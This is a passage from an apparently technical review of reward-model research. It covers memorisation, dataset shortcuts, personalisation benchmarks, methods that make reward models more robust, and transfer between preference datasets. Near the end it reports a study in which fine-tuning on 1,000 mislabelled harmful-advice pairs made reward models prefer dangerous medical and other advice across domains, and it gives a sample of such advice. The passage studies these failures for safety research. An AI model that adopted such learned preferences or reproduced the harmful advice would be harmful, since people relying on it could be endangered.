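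| Group of features | Dataset | Pair in training | Pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | PRISM | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Strength of the preference | Community | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the response | PRISM | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Rater's background | Community | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Length and complexity | Community | 0.10 | 0.20 |
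| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | PRISM | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Memory spent on easy pairs

PRISM's scores show how strongly a rater preferred one response to another. The models did better on training pairs when the preference was stronger, but on other pairs this made little difference except at the extremes. Training therefore made the models more confident about clear-cut training pairs without making them much better at recognising clear-cut pairs elsewhere.

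Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the Bradley–Terry loss leads reward models to memorise obvious pairs, because it keeps falling as the score difference grows, even when the ranking is already right. Raising the difference from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05 without changing which response wins. On a contested pair, a large difference is risky because the loss is high if the label goes the other way. They call memorising the obvious pairs a misallocation of memory, since an ideal reward model would handle those with general rules and memorise the difficult and controversial ones.

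That ideal is open to question. When people are evenly split on a pair, one rater's choice is close to random, and a model that memorised it would be overconfident. The set-up may also partly explain the result. For PRISM, the researchers built the rater's score gap into the training loss, following earlier work in which this helped on clear-cut pairs and hurt on close ones. They had no such scores for Community, so they estimated the strength of a preference from prompts that several people answered. On those prompts, the same pair can appear with opposite labels. A model that gives each response a single score can't fit both labels, so it is bound to do better on the majority's choice.

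### Traces of how the data was collected

On PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models are not given this information, but they can pick up each model's style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the raters' average scores did. When a rater rejected a response from a generally popular model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and far worse if they had not. They had evidently learned to favour responses from popular models and memorised the exceptions in the training data.

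Within PRISM, favouring responses from popular models is reasonable, because those models write better answers on average. But when a developer trains a policy, all the responses come from the same model, so authorship no longer helps to tell them apart. The reward models did substantially worse when both responses came from one model, even on pairs they had trained on.

In Community, raters with at most a secondary education stood out because the reward models did much worse on their pairs without training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these raters didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but that nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the effect as an artefact of data collection. We can't confirm this from the data, because almost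 everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the wave from that of education. These raters may have different tastes, in which case the reward models failed to generalise to a new group.

### Length and compliance

Differences in length and complexity affected the models' rankings about twice as much for pairs of responses they had not seen as for pairs they had. On unseen pairs, the models favoured the longer, more complex response. During training, they had memorised the pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter, simpler one. The same happened with compliance. Models easily ranked pairs in which the rater preferred the response that did as asked, but they had to memorise the pairs in which the rater preferred a refusal.

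A separate analysis, which used features learned by a network instead of the researchers' list, found similar results for PRISM. The pairs that models ranked well in either case tended to have long, neutral, compliant winners. The strongly memorised pairs had brief winners, sometimes a single word. On Community the features were much harder to tell apart, probably because one model wrote all the responses.

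The features for sycophancy contributed surprisingly little overall. Contrary to expectation, the models did markedly worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. These reward models, at least, had not learned a general rule that favours agreeing with the user's assumptions.

Shortcuts raise accuracy on the data they come from. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. On a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, the AUROC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Some of these inputs carry information about quality, but the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the models could have made the same gain by learning only how that dataset's raters felt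 about length and refusals.

The main limit of the memorisation study is the size of its models. The researchers repeated a reduced version with a 3-billion-parameter model and got strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation, but many current reward models are larger still. LoRA trained only 2% of the weights, and earlier studies mostly agree that this leads to less memorisation than training all of them. But the researchers also made three passes through the data, although accuracy peaked after the first and then fell from 72% to 69% on Community and from 65% to 63% on PRISM. A developer would normally have stopped earlier and seen less memorisation. The results are also associations, so showing that a feature causes the behaviour would require changing that feature and measuring the effect.

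### Raters with other tastes

A conventional reward model gives a response the same score whoever the user is, so it can't satisfy two people who want different things from the same prompt. Two recent benchmarks test how much this matters, one that states the user's taste in the prompt and one that leaves it unstated.

The prompts in RMGAP state the preference, but the best model still picked the right response out of four only about half the time. Zhou and Li generated responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition, which suits a terse and formal response, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a chatty one. The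 prompts gave the models all the information they needed, so a lack of information about the user can't explain their failures.

Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions. The best conventional reward model did so for 58% of prompts. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, was just as good at picking the best one but kept the same order for only 16% of prompts. The test is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure, but it suggests that a score can depend heavily on how a user phrases a request. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, all in English, so real users' requests may be easier or harder to satisfy.

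Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the unstated case in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, they had Gemini-3-Flash write one response that met these wishes and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the user's wishes on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on general quality.

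The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject area, though having written the responses may have helped it. More importantly, the standard test withholds all information about the user, so a model must guess what they want from the question alone. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal wishes and what most people like. Their annotators also rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful in general, so a reward model could do fairly well by picking the more helpful response and ignoring the user.

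Ma and colleagues then gave the models each user's past questions and the stories behind them. Accuracy fell, probably because reward models don't normally train on such material. When another model first turned the history into a short list of what the user was likely to want, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. So the history contains useful information, but conventional reward models can't extract it unaided. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better, scoring between 49% and 68%, although the researchers had to adapt them to a dataset with only one question per user.

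### Building pairs that break the shortcut

One way to keep a reward model from relying on a shortcut is to add training pairs in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* (robust reward model) without collecting new ratings or writing new text.

Their method takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and adds four responses borrowed from two other random prompts. It labels both original responses as better than every borrowed one, even when the rater rejected the original response and chose the borrowed one for its own prompt. This gives eight new pairs. It labels any two borrowed responses as a tie, because neither answers the prompt, which gives six more. A model that relies on length, bullet points or a stock opening phrase gets many of these pairs wrong. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer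 than the rejected ones. In the enlarged data, chosen and rejected responses were the longer one almost equally often.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that such pairs are too coarse, because an answer about the wrong subject is easy to reject. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The rewrite may still change other things. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also pairs the two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns not to favour the longer version when neither is relevant. The table gives invented examples of each kind of pair.

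| Method | Question | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | How do plants make food? | Long, correct answer | Short, vague answer | A wins |
| RRM | How do plants make food? | Short, vague answer | Long pasta recipe | A wins |
| RRM | How do plants make food? | Long pasta recipe | One-line travel tip | Tie |
| Crome | How do plants make food? | Long, correct answer | Same answer with a factual error | A wins |
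| Crome | How do I change a tyre? | Long, correct answer about plants | Same answer with a factual error | Tie |

Ties need their own loss. For two responses whose scores differ by $\Delta$, Crome uses the average of the losses for either one winning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A difference of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13.

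Both groups used Gemma-2-9B to build reward models that compare two responses directly. They tested these models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The figures are the percentages of pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Study | Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | 80.6 | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
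| Liu and colleagues | RRM | 84.2 | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

RRM's clearest gain, on hard chat comparisons, appears in both the original study and one by Srivastava and colleagues, who used a different set of ratings. Its other effects don't replicate. Safety improved and reasoning got worse in the original study, while Srivastava and colleagues found the reverse. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by a separate team, also reports that RRM's approach is effective.

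Liu and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by adding an artificial shortcut, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then had reward models pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which began with this phrase. The RRM-trained model picked those responses less often than the ordinary one. Policies trained with RRM also wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and did better in comparisons that correct for length. Leaving out the ties made little difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing relevant responses with irrelevant ones.

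RRM removes only shortcuts that don't depend on the prompt. Whether a response complies depends on what the prompt requests, and RRM's new pairs always reward the response that addresses the prompt, so they don't train a model to stop favouring compliance over a justified refusal. Crome can counter this preference if the language model lists safety among the attributes that matter, which may explain why its largest gain over RRM was on safety.

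Srivastava and colleagues also tested their models on inputs that had been paraphrased, padded with irrelevant text, or otherwise altered without changing the meaning. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 such alterations, though it had not trained on any of them. It still lost about 20% of its accuracy on the altered inputs, compared with 22% for RRM, so most of the fragility remained. Crome's average score was higher than RRM's in all six combinations of base model and type of reward model, but it did worse than RRM on hard chat comparisons in three of them and on ordinary chat in five.

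Some of Crome's advantage may come from the language model that writes the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them in the main experiments, and its knowledge of what makes an answer accurate or safe passes into the training data. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the reward model it helped to train. The method also requires several language model calls for every original pair. Srivastava and colleagues don't know how well it would handle shortcuts very different from those its pairs cover.

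Relying on a language model's list of attributes also assumes that everyone values the same things. In Zhou and Li's prompts, the user wants a casual tone or a terse answer. A method that treats style as noise could remove preferences like these along with shortcuts, unless the prompt makes clear whether the style is a preference or a shortcut.

Matched pairs can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In a conventional reward model, the last layer multiplies the response's representation by a list of weights, $w$, to get the score. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and deceptively attractive responses to find the directions in which their representations differ, then removes the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

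$$w' = w - Pw$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the directions found. Moving a representation along those directions no longer changes the score. On 1,203 pairs covering 13 ways of exploiting a reward model, the method made eight reward models more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general accuracy. It needs only a few examples, but they must show a weakness that somebody has already found, whereas Crome's pairs don't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance.

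## Moving a reward model from one preference dataset to another

Extra training pairs can remove some shortcuts, but the reward model still learns what counted as a good response in one dataset. Another team may have collected its comparisons with different prompts, language models and rater instructions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness or harmlessness dataset and tested them on others in the same category.

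In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that the strong model already represents what makes a response good, so that even flawed labels can bring this knowledge out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set-up and found that it worked poorly for reward models, which usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and what the strong model could reach with correct labels.

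### Six datasets and two pairs of models

| Dataset | Training pairs | Average length of preferred response (tokens) | Preferred response is longer | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 56 | 59% | People chose between two responses |
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 389 | 56% | Several people graded each pair |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 rated several qualities |
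| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 38 | 43% | People chose between two responses |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 82 | 38% | Which response is safer |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 47 | 34% | Several responsible-AI criteria |

The first three datasets are about helpfulness and the last three about harmlessness. The datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling, so Le and colleagues can't attribute a drop in accuracy to any one of these. The tests are also unlikely to expose a length bias. Longer responses win slightly more often in all three helpfulness datasets, and shorter ones win more often in all three harmlessness datasets, so a length bias learned from one dataset would help a little on the other two of the same type.

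Le and colleagues split each training set in half. They trained a weak teacher model on the first half with the original labels, then used it to label the second half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is the preferred response. They trained a stronger student model only on these probabilities. The teacher and student were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B in one pair, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in the other. For comparison, they also trained the larger model in each pair on the original labels.

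Three measures compare the student with its teacher. The source gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The OOD gain is the same difference on another dataset. Net transfer subtracts any loss on the source dataset from the OOD gain:

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{OOD gain} - \max(0,\, -\text{source gain})$$

One of the methods they tested, SEAM, has the strong model write out principles for judging a pair before the weak model picks the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 15.67 points less accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 9.95 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful. These differences sum to a net transfer of −5.72 points. Counting the HelpSteer3 loss makes sense for a developer who needs both kinds of judgement, but the out-of-distribution gain of 9.95 points is more relevant to one who only cares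 about Anthropic Helpful.

### Penalising drift from the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset replaces general features in the pretrained model with features that are useful only for that dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises this kind of change. It begins by making a frozen copy of the student before training. For each pair, the student's scores give a Bradley–Terry probability $p$ that A wins. The preference loss compares this with the teacher's probability $q$:

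$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

If the teacher gives A a 70% chance, this loss is lowest when the student does too. The frozen copy then reads the same two responses. At the last layer, both networks have a hidden state for each token, which is a long vector of numbers. ANCHOR measures how far apart the student's and the copy's vectors are, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the response and the $d$ numbers in each vector:

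$$D(y) = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \rVert^2$$

The total loss adds this distance for both responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,[D(y_A) + D(y_B)]$$

Le and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. Training took about 14% longer in a representative run. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training, so the reward model needs no extra resources to use.

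The table shows OOD gains on the helpfulness datasets, in percentage points, for plain weak-to-strong training and for ANCHOR.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama, plain | Llama, ANCHOR | Qwen, plain | Qwen, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 8.19 | −0.04 | −2.61 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 4.80 | 7.93 | 0.17 | 4.69 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 2.08 | 5.57 | 8.96 |
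| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 4.98 | 5.61 | 5.15 | 5.73 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 5.79 | 6.01 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 0.60 | 4.41 | 1.37 | 3.13 |

Llama trained on HelpSteer3 improved the most. With plain training, it was 75.7% accurate on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, which is little better than guessing. ANCHOR raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 61.2%. ANCHOR also raised its accuracy at picking the best of four UltraFeedback responses from 45.2% to 48.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

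Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR than without it, and changing the penalty strength or the layer didn't fix this. The weak labels don't seem to be the cause, because the large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, which is also below the weak teacher's 59.4%. SEAM, which draws on the strong model's own principles, reached 67.6%. The two datasets may reflect different preferences, in which case learning HelpSteer3's preferences more faithfully would not help on Anthropic Helpful. Differences in how the teams collected their data, like those that can be detected in PRISM and Community, could have the same effect.

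Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with plain training, SEAM and a method that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions. This count overstates ANCHOR's advantage because it includes some results twice. OOD gain and net transfer are the same number when a student does at least as well as its teacher on the source dataset. In accuracy on unfamiliar datasets alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of 24 cases and SEAM in 7. On average, ANCHOR was 0.9 points more accurate than plain training on unfamiliar datasets, and less than half a point more accurate on the harmlessness ones. Differences of that size are hard to interpret for any single pair of datasets, because the standard deviation across three training runs was as high as 0.77 points.

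Plain training also did better than the paper's title implies, since the student matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 cases. The bigger problem is that the student scored an average of 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the target dataset. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels still fell 5.22 points short, so weak labels account for only 1.15 points of the gap. ANCHOR reduced that part to 0.23 points, but its students still fell 5.45 points short of the model trained on the target dataset.

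### Keeping the ability to write

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the next-word layer that developers usually remove from a reward model. In their method, GRM, the scoring layer and the next-word layer share the same hidden states, and the network trains on both tasks at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

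The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the second term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the text of the chosen response. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, this term has little weight, but it discourages changes to the hidden states that would ruin the model's ability to write. Unlike ANCHOR, this version needs no frozen copy.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, then tested it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human preferences between chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. "Frozen" means they trained only the scoring layer, and "ensemble" is the average score of three ordinary reward models.

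| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
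| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM helped more on HHH-Alignment than on familiar data, and more with 40,000 training pairs than with 400,000. Trained on 40,000 pairs, it was more accurate on both unfamiliar datasets than an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. The extra layer in GRM's scoring part doesn't explain the gain, because a version without it, built on Mistral-7B and trained on 40,000 pairs, scored 78.3 on RewardBench against 68.2 for the ordinary model.

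### Making two datasets look alike

ANCHOR and GRM use no data from the target dataset. Developers often have plenty of target prompts and responses and lack only the preference labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses this unlabelled data to train the network to represent source and target examples so similarly that they cannot be distinguished by their representations.

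DIAL adds a second output layer, the critic, next to the one that produces the reward. Training alternates between two steps. First the critic learns to give source examples higher values than target examples, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Then the network changes its representations to shrink the difference between those values, while also learning to rank the labelled source pairs. If $d$ is the critic's output, $\psi$ its weights and $\theta$ the weights of the language model, the contest is:

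$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d]$$

A further penalty stops the critic's output from changing too steeply. With this limit, the largest difference that the critic can find is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least "work" needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on the error in the target domain:

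$$\text{error}_{\text{target}} \le \text{error}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, and $K$ limits how fast the reward model's score can change between inputs. The bound assumes the same true reward applies in both domains. This assumption is reasonable when the target data is a translation of the source data, but it may well be false for HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful.

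Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of shift, using reward models built from Gemma-2B. They compared it with ordinary training on the source data and with a text-generation loss like GRM's. The first three rows show average accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human essay grades.

| Shift | Source data only | With text loss | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
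| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to ordinary internet writing | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL performed as well as training on target labels for the translated data, but it closed only a small part of the gap for essays. The essay test most resembles supervising work that people can't easily judge, because grading a fragment is easier than grading a whole essay. The text loss helped only on essays and made performance much worse when there were just ten labelled examples, so GRM's results may depend on the data and the implementation.

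Wu and Choudhury also warn that the network may align the two datasets without carrying over the right concept. It could match good responses in one dataset with bad responses in the other, and the critic could not detect this because it isn't given the labels. This did not happen in a small test in which the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained only on fruit, for example, learned to pick whatever wasn't a fruit and did about as well as guessing on other foods. DIAL found the odd one out among those other foods as well. More varied target data should make a false match harder to sustain.

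### Using the policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting policy. The result can still score responses, through what researchers call its implicit reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

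An implicit reward model gives a response a high score if training has made that response much more likely. An explicit reward model is the conventional kind, with its own scoring layer. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares explicit and implicit reward models in five settings. In three, the researchers trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. The other two change only the prompts or only the responses. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across the five settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The explicit model also led to better policies. After two further rounds of DPO on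 newly labelled responses, a policy beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons when the explicit model supplied the labels, and in 11.1% when the implicit model did.

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder job, since it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers behind *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, namely a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time without being able to produce a single correct route. They trace the difference to wording instead. Suppose an explicit model's hidden states stay fixed and only its scoring layer learns. One training step on a pair then changes the score of a new response by

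$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The last factor is positive when the new response's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. If paraphrases have similar hidden states, their scores rise and fall together. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, and a step that raises a response's score can lower the score of its paraphrase.

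The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement to disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. The gap was smaller on more realistic data, and it reversed when the subject changed instead of the wording. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models scored 66.5% and implicit models 60.2% on paraphrased and translated responses, but on maths and code the explicit models scored 62.1% and the implicit ones 72.0%.

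### Does fine-tuning damage transferable features?

ANCHOR and GRM are both based on the claim that pretrained models have features that would transfer to new data, and that preference training damages those features. Yang and colleagues took the idea from research on image classifiers. A new output layer starts from random values, and training can distort useful features while the network adapts to that layer.

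The GRM results test this claim fairly directly, since a frozen network can't suffer such damage. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model was less accurate than the ordinary one on familiar data but 3.7 points more accurate on HHH-Alignment, as the claim predicts. But there was no real difference on MT-Bench, and with 40,000 pairs or more the ordinary model was more accurate on both benchmarks. Damage may therefore matter when data is scarce, but GRM kept its advantage with 400,000 pairs, where fine-tuning was clearly better than freezing the features.

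Le and colleagues confirmed that ANCHOR's penalty generally keeps the hidden states closer to the pretrained ones. They also froze their HelpSteer3-trained Llama models and fitted a simple linear classifier to the hidden states, using HelpSteer3's original labels. Compared with plain training, ANCHOR made this classifier 4.9 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, but also 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3. Across all the experiments, the average improvement was 1.1 points on the source datasets and 0.9 on the others. These results suggest that ANCHOR does not mainly protect features needed for transfer, because most of the benefit should then appear on unfamiliar data.

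Overfitting to the teacher's mistakes would explain why both improved. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, reward models began to copy their teacher's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Le and colleagues trained for three passes. If overfitting is the cause, anything that restrains training might help, and Le and colleagues tried several restraints on Llama with HelpSteer3 as the source.

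| Method | Source gain | OOD gain, Anthropic Helpful | OOD gain, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Undoing a quarter of the weight changes | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Stopping early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Training fewer added weights | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalising changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every restraint improved transfer to both datasets, and penalising changes to the weights beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. Restraint in general therefore explains part of ANCHOR's gain, but not all of it, because ANCHOR did far better on Anthropic Helpful, and because stopping early and training fewer weights didn't help Qwen. The hidden states still had to be able to change, since the weakest of the three penalty strengths that Le and colleagues tried was best or tied for best in all nine tests.

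Other results are hard to explain if fine-tuning simply damages a model's features. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit linear classifiers to a strong model's activations on ordinary language tasks. The classifiers' accuracy was 72% before fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on a weak model's labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the activations. But they tested on the same tasks they trained on, so fine-tuning might still have damaged features useful for other tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary models gained about half as much as GRM on HHH-Alignment and slightly more than GRM on MT-Bench, without any protection for the models' features. DIAL deliberately changes the hidden states and still improves transfer.

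GRM may also work partly by teaching the model something new. Burns and colleagues trained strong models to predict the text of both good and bad responses, without preference labels, before turning them into reward models. This raised the share of the gap they recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. GRM's text loss also trains the model on the responses, so it could have a similar effect.

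A cleaner test would apply ANCHOR to a strong model trained on a dataset's original labels, without the weak teacher's errors. If the 5.22-point shortfall then shrank, damaged features would be a likely cause. If it didn't, the datasets' raters probably disagree about what a good response is, and staying close to the pretrained model would help only where its values match those of the new raters.

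## How narrow preferences spread, and what the base model contributes

Preference data contains people's choices but not their reasons, so a reward model can learn a much broader rule than its trainers intended. Researchers found a case of this in language models and called it emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

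Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether the same thing happens to reward models. They started with two leading open models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 more pairs from a single domain, either medical or financial advice, with the harmful response labelled as better.

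### Bad advice in one domain

Each pair contains a sound answer and a plausible but harmful answer to an everyday question. In one example, a two-year-old has had her first seizure, during a fever. Both answers identify it as a febrile seizure, but the sound one tells the parent to have her seen that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

Puri and Prakash tried to exclude simpler rules that the models might learn. The two answers in each pair are similar in length and equally hedged. The users state no beliefs or plans for an answer to agree with. Half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous, and the other half talk the user out of something necessary. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs, and a different one, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the 799 test pairs, so recognising DeepSeek's style would not help on the test.

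They also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better. The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test domain | Before | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22.2% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
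| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

In the seven domains outside its training data, the model preferred the harmful answer 86.0% of the time after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The paper gives the overall financial figure as 97.6% in its main table and 95.5% elsewhere. The table above uses 97.6%, which matches the average of the eight domains. The Qwen-based model's overall figures were 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

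The control's politer answers were 29% longer than the others and tended to be vaguer. The harmful test answers are also the more reassuring ones, so learning to favour a soothing tone may explain part of the control's 9.5%.

The effect was weaker on eight open-ended questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 0.5% of these pairs before either kind of training, 16.9% after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. Most of these harmful preferences were on questions close to personal advice. After medical and financial training respectively, the rates were 69% and 90% on a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures.

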